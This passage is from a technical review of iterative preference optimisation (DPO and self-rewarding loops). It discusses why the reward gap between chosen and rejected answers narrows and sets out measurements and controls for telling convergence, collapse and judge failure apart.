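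Repeated rounds also enlarge a small advantage. Worse rejected answers may improve the policy slightly in one round, and the improved policy writes better chosen answers for the next. The final lead of 9.4 points for anchored negatives therefore includes some improvement in chosen quality, even though the method never changes how it selects the chosen answer. The anchored run's extra gain in the second round, 3.4 points or 2.9 with length control, is a better estimate of the direct effect. It is still larger than the 0.8 to 1.4 points from swapping rejected answers in existing data.

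Widening the gap helped in nearly every comparison, which is evidence against the idea that close pairs are generally better. These results also make it unlikely that a moderately narrow gap alone causes a large slowdown. A nearly closed gap might, but only the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments are relevant to that case, and they also changed several other things.

### Restoring variety

Some remedies try to restore variety without widening the gap. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) set a quality threshold, then choose the most unusual of the high-scoring samples and reject the most typical of the low-scoring ones. If "high" and "low" each cover a quarter of the range of scores, a pair's gap can be as small as half that range, whereas ordinary selection always uses the full range.

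"Diverse Preference Optimization" gives its clearest test with pairs that have no reward gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The starting model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. Every answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, so the gap was zero when the method paired a rare valid answer with a common one. Training also included some ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect quality. Diversity, averaged over the three attributes, was up to 30.1% higher than the starting model's and up to 45.6% higher than online DPO's. Online DPO used only pairs of valid and invalid answers and updated its samples throughout training.

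Pairs with no reward gap can therefore teach a policy something useful if the labels carry other information, in this case which answer was rarer. The experiment used a single prompt, so it shows that a policy can recover variety, but it doesn't show that variety restarts stalled progress. In a second task, which asked for five keywords for a story, diversity rose by 74.6% with similar quality.

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested variety by training Mistral-7B for six rounds on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. They used an answer key to pair right answers with wrong ones. Their method drew on samples from all earlier rounds, removed extreme outliers and then picked answers one at a time to make the selected set as varied as possible. The table compares it with plain iterative DPO when both sampled 50 answers per question. The first two rows measure variety among correct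 answers.

| Measure | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, plain | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with one answer | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

The answers became much more varied, but accuracy hardly changed. Under every method, accuracy usually peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds and then levelled off. The more varied model also solved slightly fewer MATH problems in 50 tries. The loss of variety doesn't seem to have caused the plateau in accuracy here, although preserving variety may be worthwhile for other reasons.

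DIVE's old samples resemble anchored negatives because some of the rejected answers come from weaker versions of the policy. Adding the old samples without the selection step changed GSM8K accuracy by 0.3 points or less. It raised MATH accuracy by 1.8 points with 10 samples per question and by 0.4 points with 50. With a pass-or-fail judge, old answers can't widen the reward gap, but they can supply wrong answers to questions that the current policy always gets right.

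Sampling more answers per question did not by itself preserve variety. Raising the number from 10 to 50 lowered the word-sequence measure of variety on GSM8K from 0.345 to 0.309. Qin and colleagues also found that reusing old answers preserved more variety than drawing more new ones, and used 60 samples per question over the six rounds instead of 210.

Raising the sampling temperature is an easier way to get varied answers. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 problems. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they used 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last. They report further gains and a final average of 48.2% on five benchmarks. Without a run at constant temperature, it isn't clear how much of the late improvement came from the higher temperature rather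 than the three extra rounds of training.

### New problems when the old ones become too easy

With a pass-or-fail judge, a policy can run out of usable pairs because it has mastered its training problems. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that K samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

$$1-p^{K}-(1-p)^{K}.$$

With eight samples per prompt, the formula predicts a usable pair for 99% of prompts when the success rate is 50%, 34% when it is 95% and only 8% when it is 99%. At a 99% success rate, getting back to 34% would take 41 samples per prompt. The formula is symmetric, so problems that the policy solves only 1% of the time yield usable pairs just as rarely as those it solves 99% of the time.

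*DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usable-pair rate up by adding new problems. After each round, a much larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B, is given questions that the policy answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, along with one of the wrong answers to each. For each question, it writes a new problem that tests the same misunderstanding. In one example, the policy integrated 1/x² from −1 to 1 without accounting for the function being infinite at 0. The teacher then wrote a problem asking for the integral of 1/(x−2)² from 1 to 4, where the function is infinite at 2. The method favours topics that have recently produced many usable pairs, but chooses more topics at random when the usable-pair rate falls. At a rate of 60%, for example, a fifth of the new problems are on random topics.

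The team trained three models for seven rounds with 3,000 problems per round and eight answers per problem. They compared DIAG with two fixed sets of problems, one from the public NuminaMath collection and one that the same teacher had written in advance. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Start | NuminaMath | Teacher's fixed set | DIAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
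| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.9% | 35.4% | 35.9% | 37.4% |

In a separate ten-round run, the share of problems that produced usable pairs rose from about 59% to 83% with DIAG. It fell with both fixed sets, though only to about 55%.

Having more pairs explains only part of DIAG's advantage. When Chen, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 pairs from each source, DIAG led NuminaMath by 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 in the main experiment. The remaining lead suggests that DIAG's problems were also better suited to the model. Removing the failed question and the wrong answer from the teacher's prompt lowered the main result by 1.5 points, and removing only the wrong answer lowered it by 0.7.

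The comparison with the teacher's fixed set is fairly well controlled, because both versions used the same teacher and the same number of problems. But the teacher received the policy's mistakes only in DIAG, so the new problems carried some of a stronger model's information about how to correct them. The results fit a limited form of convergence, in which the policy has learned most of what it can from its current problems and improves again on new ones. They don't rule out a loss of variety, since a policy that writes the same wrong solution every time also produces no usable pair.

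### The missing control

None of these experiments widens the gap while keeping the chosen answers, their length and the compute the same. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes closest by swapping only the rejected answers, but it used a single round of training on existing data, where the gap was never close to zero.

One way to run the control would be to train a model by plain self-rewarding until its outside gap has nearly closed, then make two copies of it. Both copies would train for one round on the same prompts and chosen answers, with the same number of pairs and training steps, and the experimenters would draw the same pool of samples for each. The first copy's rejected answers would come from the current policy, and the second copy's would come from the initial model and be matched to them in length. Copying the model late in the run matters because two policies that train separately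 for several rounds will write different chosen answers.

If the second copy improved more, the narrow gap was slowing training. An outside judge could then remove the wrongly labelled pairs from both sets. If the second copy's advantage disappeared, label errors probably caused the slowdown. If the advantage remained, the answers themselves had become too similar. If the two copies improved equally from the start, the gains from Temporal Self-Rewarding would need another explanation, such as longer or better chosen answers.

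## Measurements that tell the explanations apart

Training copies of a model on different pairs is the most direct way to find out why its reward gap narrowed, but it takes the most compute. Measurements that take less compute can rule out some explanations first, and several need only answers that the loop has already sampled.

### The limits of token entropy

Training software often logs token entropy already. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The entropy of that distribution is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. Average entropy can stay level while diversity falls, and it can fall for harmless reasons, though engineers often read a fall as a loss of diversity.

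The clearest failure comes from image generators. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, used reinforcement learning on flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The pictures for each prompt grew more alike and their rewards drew together, while policy entropy stayed constant. It could not have changed. Each step draws from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose variance $v$ is fixed in advance. For a picture made of $d$ numbers, the entropy of a step is

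$$\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,v).$$

Training changes only the mean, which doesn't appear in the formula.

Training can change a language model's entropy, but average entropy mixes several things. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with six reinforcement learning objectives. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 71.0%. Another, KL-Cov, left the smaller model with more entropy than the similar Clip-Cov did, but with lower accuracy (62.6% against 65.4%).

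Wrong answers also had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 models compared. If the entropy is 0.3 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, raising the share of right answers from 50% to 90% lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.33, although neither kind of answer has become less varied.

Entropy can even fall while a model's strategies multiply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, separated phrases that plan a solution from routine steps such as arithmetic. Routine tokens are far more common, and the models soon became confident about them, which pulled the average down. Meanwhile the variety of planning phrases rose in the Qwen models, along with accuracy. (The answers also got longer, which leaves room for more such phrases.)

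High entropy isn't reassuring either. In *RAGEN-2*, models trained on games and other agent tasks kept writing varied reasoning that had stopped depending on the prompt. The paper's test computes how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in its batch, then counts how often the prompt it was written for gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the prompt would be matched to the right one only one time in 64. Across training runs, a related measure correlated with task success at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

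Entropy is still a useful warning sign within a single run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends reading it together with validation scores and never comparing it across tasks. Entropy stayed at 3.84 in one family of runs and about 0.8 in another, but that difference does not show which was healthier.

### Scoring every sample

A better starting point is to have an outside judge score all N answers to each prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score only the chosen and rejected answers, which gives the gap but cannot show whether reward spread or judge agreement fell. Scoring the other five of their seven samples would have distinguished between these explanations. This test is proposed here based on the gap formula and is not an established method.

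The reward spread is averaged over all prompts. The agreement between the two judges is the correlation between their scores, pooled across prompts after subtracting each judge's average for each prompt. Without the subtraction, two judges whose scores are unrelated within every prompt could still show a correlation of 0.5, because both score easy prompts higher. Using only the chosen and rejected answers also inflates the correlation, because these are the answers that the picking judge scored highest and lowest. A true agreement of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.83. With seven answers to each of 500 prompts, the sampling error of the agreement is about 0.02.

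Suppose three training runs each sample seven answers per prompt, and the outside gap falls from 1.62 to 0.18 in all three, but for different reasons.

| | Start | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spread | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Judge agreement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Label accuracy | 90% | 90% | 55% | 65% |
| Gap if the outside judge picked the pairs | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.89 |
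| Pairs needed to detect the gap | 5 | 5 | 480 | 50 |

The label accuracies assume normally distributed scores and an outside judge that is always right. In run A, the answers have become very similar in quality, but the labels are as accurate as at the start. In run B, the answers vary as much as ever, but the labels are little better than chance. If the outside judge picked the pairs from the same samples, the gap would be 2.70 in run B and only 0.30 in run A, so a better judge would help run B a lot but run A very little.

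The last row gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a nonzero gap at the 5% significance level. That number is about 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)². Individual gaps in run B have a standard deviation of 1.4, so their average of 0.18 is hard to detect. Distinguishing it from a gap of 0.09 in another round would take about 3,900 pairs from each round.

Random errors in the outside judge's scores can make one run look like another. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, run A will show a spread of 0.32 and an agreement of 0.21, almost exactly the same as run C. Scoring every answer twice makes it possible to correct for this. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the variance in quality without the random errors, and its square root is the corrected spread. The corrected agreement is the raw agreement multiplied by the raw spread and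 divided by the corrected spread. With this much noise, the number of pairs needed rises to about 50 in run A, 520 in run B and 100 in run C.

Scoring twice doesn't remove errors that recur, such as a taste for long answers.

### Checking the labels

Label accuracy needs a more careful check on a smaller set of pairs. The outside judge compares the chosen and rejected answers twice, swapping their order the second time, because language models often favour an answer for its position. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used such a test and kept only the pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.

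Dropping the inconsistent pairs makes the labels look more accurate than they are, since those pairs tend to be the closest in quality. Suppose the outside judge is consistent on 600 of 1,000 pairs and agrees with the training label on 80% of them. If the labels on the other 400 are random, overall accuracy is 68%. Counting each inconsistent pair as half right gives the same figure.

The outside judge makes mistakes too, so people or an automatic checker should mark a subset. If the outside judge is right with probability $q$ and agrees with the training labels on a share $a$ of pairs, the label accuracy is

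$$p=\frac{a+q-1}{2q-1}.$$

If an outside judge is right 80% of the time and agrees with 62% of the training labels, the labels are right 70% of the time. This correction assumes the outside judge and the judge that produced the labels err independently. If both prefer long answers, it overstates the labels' accuracy.

The kind of labeling error can matter more than the error rate. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO ranked 63.3% of answer pairs correctly. Flipping 40% of the training labels at random lowered this to 57.0%, while flipping only 10% in a way that depended on length lowered it to 51.7%. Random errors are also easier to correct for. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspect pairs less weight. Even with 30% of labels flipped at random, its model won 55.1% of comparisons against a model trained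 with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

A label accuracy of 70% may be workable if the errors are random, while 90% may not be if the errors correlate with answer length. Computing accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter helps, because an overall figure of 75% could be the average of 95% for one group and 55% for the other.

Verdicts carry less information than scores. Telling run B's 55% from chance takes about 750 pairs, although run C's 65% takes only about 85.

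### Comparing with saved versions

For the next measurement, the current model and several saved versions generate new answers to prompts held out of training, and the outside judge compares the answers. Yuan and colleagues compared each round's model with the previous round's.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor isn't enough if preferences are cyclic. In the case that Chen, He and colleagues studied, a policy can move from A to C to B and back to A. Every version beats its predecessor, yet the fourth is no better than the first. Comparing the third version with the first would reveal the problem, because the third loses.

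Win rates also need a correction for length. One way is to fit the probability of a win as $\sigma(a+b\,\Delta)$, where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and report $\sigma(a)$, the expected win rate at equal length. If better answers need more words, this correction removes some real progress, so the raw win rate should be reported too.

Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 800 prompts, but detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. A win rate near 50% after a single round is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped. Comparing the current model with the one from two or three rounds earlier helps, because small gains add up.

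Simple counts of a model's behaviour can give an earlier warning than its scores. In failed runs of a search agent, Verma saw the number of turns per task spike about 15 steps before the reward fell.

### Counting distinct good answers

Win rates use one answer per prompt and cannot show whether the policy has lost its alternatives. For problems with checkable answers, pass@k can. Given $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate for a problem is

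$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ include a correct one.

A policy can also keep its pass@k while writing the same solution every time, so variety among correct solutions needs a separate measurement. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by method and computed the effective number of methods, $\exp(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the share of solutions that use method $i$. Two methods give a value of 2 if they are used equally often and about 1.1 if the split is 98% to 2%.

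Every trained model with reported results had lost some of its effective methods, from 0.1% to 16.3%. GTPO lost the most at both model sizes and had the lowest pass@64. In the larger model, pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6% while single-answer accuracy nearly doubled. This is good evidence that a model can improve and lose alternatives at the same time. The link between lost methods and lower pass@64 is more tentative, because the researchers trained each model only once and had just five or six to compare at each size.

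When k is large, a policy can score well by luck. A policy with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Yu and colleagues therefore counted methods only in solutions whose reasoning a separate judge accepted.

Counts of distinct wording can also mislead when the number of solutions changes. Wu and colleagues measured the proportion of equations in correct solutions that were distinct. That proportion tends to fall as a model gets more problems right, because a larger set of solutions contains proportionally more repeats. This effect can't explain their whole result, since variety also fell among wrong answers, which were becoming rarer. Comparing the same number of correct solutions from each round would remove the effect.

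For open-ended tasks, the outside judge's scores can serve as the standard instead, for example by counting distinct answers that score at least 4. The threshold must stay the same in every round.

### Repeating the tests on harder prompts

A model that has mastered its training prompts should still give answers of varying quality to harder ones. Repeating the earlier measurements on harder prompts therefore distinguishes it from a model whose answers have become alike on all prompts.

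The comparison should include an earlier version of the model on the same prompts. Harder prompts often produce a wider spread in any model, so a spread of 0.5 can look healthy even when the first-round model has a spread of 0.9. If the prompts are so hard that every answer is wrong, a pass-or-fail judge gives every answer the same score and there is no spread. Chen, Tian and colleagues plotted how often their model solved each problem, which shows directly how many problems it solved only some of the time. Measuring the spread itself on harder prompts is a proposal.

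Difficulty also affects which training method works best. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 12 combinations of model and task. Iterative DPO, or alternating it with supervised fine-tuning, did best in all eight combinations where more than half of the model's samples were correct. Plain fine-tuning on correct answers did best in three of the four where fewer were correct. Moving a DPO loop to much harder prompts may therefore require some fine-tuning first.

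### Three possible causes of run A

In run A, the labels are 90% accurate, so the judge isn't the problem. The remaining measurements can show whether the narrow spread reflects useful hard negatives, convergence or collapse.

Suppose the model still beats the previous round's version on 56% of held-out prompts at equal length, its pass@64 has stayed at 90%, and its correct solutions still use about three methods. Then the close pairs are useful hard negatives, or at least they aren't preventing progress.

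Suppose instead that the latest model wins only 50% of comparisons with each of the previous two versions, while its pass@64 and number of methods have held steady. On harder prompts its spread is 0.7, about the same as the first-round model's. This is convergence, because the model still writes varied answers wherever it still makes mistakes.

In a collapse, the win rate might also be 50%, but pass@64 has dropped to 80% and the effective number of methods to 1.2. On harder prompts, the spread is only 0.15, down from 0.7 in the first-round model, and the model makes the same mistake in nearly every sample.

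### Comparing the average gradient with individual gradients

If the readings are still unclear, the gradients can show whether updates are vanishing or cancelling out. The check is to compute each pair's DPO gradient at the start of a round, then divide the length of the average gradient by the average length of the individual gradients. This takes one backward pass per pair but no training.

The ratio is 1 if every pair pushes the parameters in the same direction. For $n$ pairs pushing in random directions, it is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.03 for 1,000 pairs. Small individual gradients suggest that the answers have become too similar. Normal-sized individual gradients with a low ratio suggest that the updates cancel each other out.

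The model learns different things from different prompts, so the ratio is well below 1 even with perfect labels and is informative only when compared with earlier rounds. Suppose that 1,000 accurately labeled pairs would give a ratio of 0.20. If only 55% of the labels were correct, the average update would shrink to a tenth of its size and the ratio would fall to about 0.037, barely above the value for pure noise. A larger sample would reduce the noise.

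With a refreshed reference, swapping the labels in a pair exactly reverses its gradient at the start of the round, so a developer can test the outside judge's labels without computing new gradients. The developer keeps one running sum of gradients for pairs on which the two judges agree and another for pairs on which they disagree. Adding the sums gives the total update under the training labels, and subtracting the second from the first gives the total under the outside judge's labels. If the ratio recovers under the outside judge's labels, bad labels were cancelling the updates.

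This test is a proposal, but *RAGEN-2* made a related measurement in reinforcement learning. It sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The gradient from the task reward was larger in groups with more variation, while the gradient from the regularisation terms, which ignore the reward, was the same size in every group. The total gradient can therefore stay large after most of the task-reward gradient has disappeared.

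*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scores individual pairs by combining the gradient weight with the curvature of the loss. Both depend only on the implicit margin, so every pair has the same score at the start of a round if the reference has just been refreshed. The measure is then useful only later in the round.

### Branching with shuffled labels

The final measurement is a training experiment that adds a third copy to the two-copy control for anchored negatives. In that control, one copy of a late checkpoint trains for a round on ordinary pairs, and the other trains on the same chosen answers paired with anchored negatives. The third copy trains on the ordinary pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in a random half of them.

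Shuffling keeps the texts and the number of training steps the same but removes the information in the labels. Since the shuffled labels are right half the time, the average update starts near zero, and the copy trained on them should end up close to the checkpoint. If the ordinary copy does better than the shuffled one, the policy is still learning from its labels. If those two tie but the anchored copy improves, the model could still learn but wasn't learning from the ordinary pairs. If all three tie, the model may have converged on these prompts, or the test may be too small to show a difference.

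An optional fourth copy tests whether the problem is a failing judge or a lack of variety. For this copy, the outside judge picks the best and worst answers from the original samples. A large gain would mean the samples contained useful differences that the loop's own judge missed.

Several studies have used similar controls:

- *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) trains several DPO models from one shared checkpoint. Its random control pairs two correct answers in random order, which changes the texts as well as the labels.
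- *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) applies its own training method to shuffled labels.
- *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) gives answers weights based on human preferences and then randomly reassigns those weights among answers to the same prompt. The real weights widened the preference margin more than any of 40 random reassignments.

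Combining shuffled labels with anchored negatives in a late round of iterative DPO is a proposal.

Each copy also needs a comparison with the starting checkpoint. Training on shuffled pairs can do some harm, so the real labels could look useful even if training on them also made the model worse, but by less. A late round may add only two points to the win rate, so the test needs thousands of held-out prompts and preferably several runs of each copy.

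### Readings and actions

The table assumes that the policy writes both answers in each pair, so it doesn't apply to SPIN.

| Measurement | Useful hard negatives | Convergence | Collapse | Failing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spread | Falls | Falls as answers reach full marks | Falls, even if answers are poor | Holds |
| Judge agreement | Holds | Holds or falls | Holds or falls | Falls |
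| Label accuracy | High | High until answers are equally good | Falls if the judge is noisy | Near 50%, or biased |
| Wins over recent versions | Continue | Stop | Stop or reverse | Stop, or come from length |
| pass@k and distinct good answers | Hold | Hold | Fall | Usually hold |
| Harder prompts | Quality improves | Spread is wide again | Spread stays narrow | Spread is wide, agreement low |
| Gradients | Add up | Cancel | Shrink or cancel | Cancel |
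| Real labels against shuffled | Real labels win | Tie | Near tie | Near tie |
| Anchored negatives | Little or no gain | Little gain | Gain | Gain |
| What to do | Continue | Stop, or change the prompts | Anchor and restore variety | Change the judge |

If the model has converged well short of full marks, a better judge may also restart progress.

Anchoring alone is probably not enough to fix a collapse. It widens the gap, but because it uses the initial model's answers only as rejected examples, it can push the policy further away from solutions it has already lost. Good answers from earlier versions of the model should also be eligible as chosen examples. If pass@k has fallen a long way, restarting from an earlier checkpoint may be better.

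### Mixed cases

Run C looks like an even mixture, since spread and agreement both fell threefold. But a smaller spread lowers agreement even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose the picking judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. The standard deviation of that error is

$$\text{spread}\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{\text{agreement}^2}-1}.$$

It was 1.33 at the start and is 1.62 in run C, so the judge has become only slightly worse. Most of the fall in agreement came from the loss of variety.

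In run C, the reduced spread among samples is the first thing to fix. Restoring the original spread with the current judge would bring the gap back to 1.42, while a perfect judge working with the current samples would bring it to only 0.89.

The same calculation gives an error of 0.15 in run A. A reward model might have an error this small because it can make the same mistake about every answer when the answers are nearly identical. A judge whose random error stayed at 1.33 would have an agreement of only 0.08 at that spread. In a self-rewarding loop with noisy grading, a loss of variety is therefore more likely to look like run C.

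Some runs will improve and lose variety at the same time, as GTPO did. Continuing such a run may be worth the lost variety if people will read only one answer from the model. The fall in pass@k matters more if they will sample many answers and check them, or if the model will go through many more rounds.

The same average spread can also come from very different sets of prompts. An average of 0.11 could mean that every prompt has a spread near 0.11, or that one prompt in ten has a spread of 1.1 and the rest have none. In the second case, the loop should keep the prompts that still produce differences and replace the others. In *RAGEN-2*, a model trained only on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards did best, and results got steadily worse with each lower quarter. Selecting prompts this way works only if the variation comes from what the model does. In a navigation game from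 the same paper, it helped when up to half of the movement was random, but the advantage disappeared when 80% or more was random.
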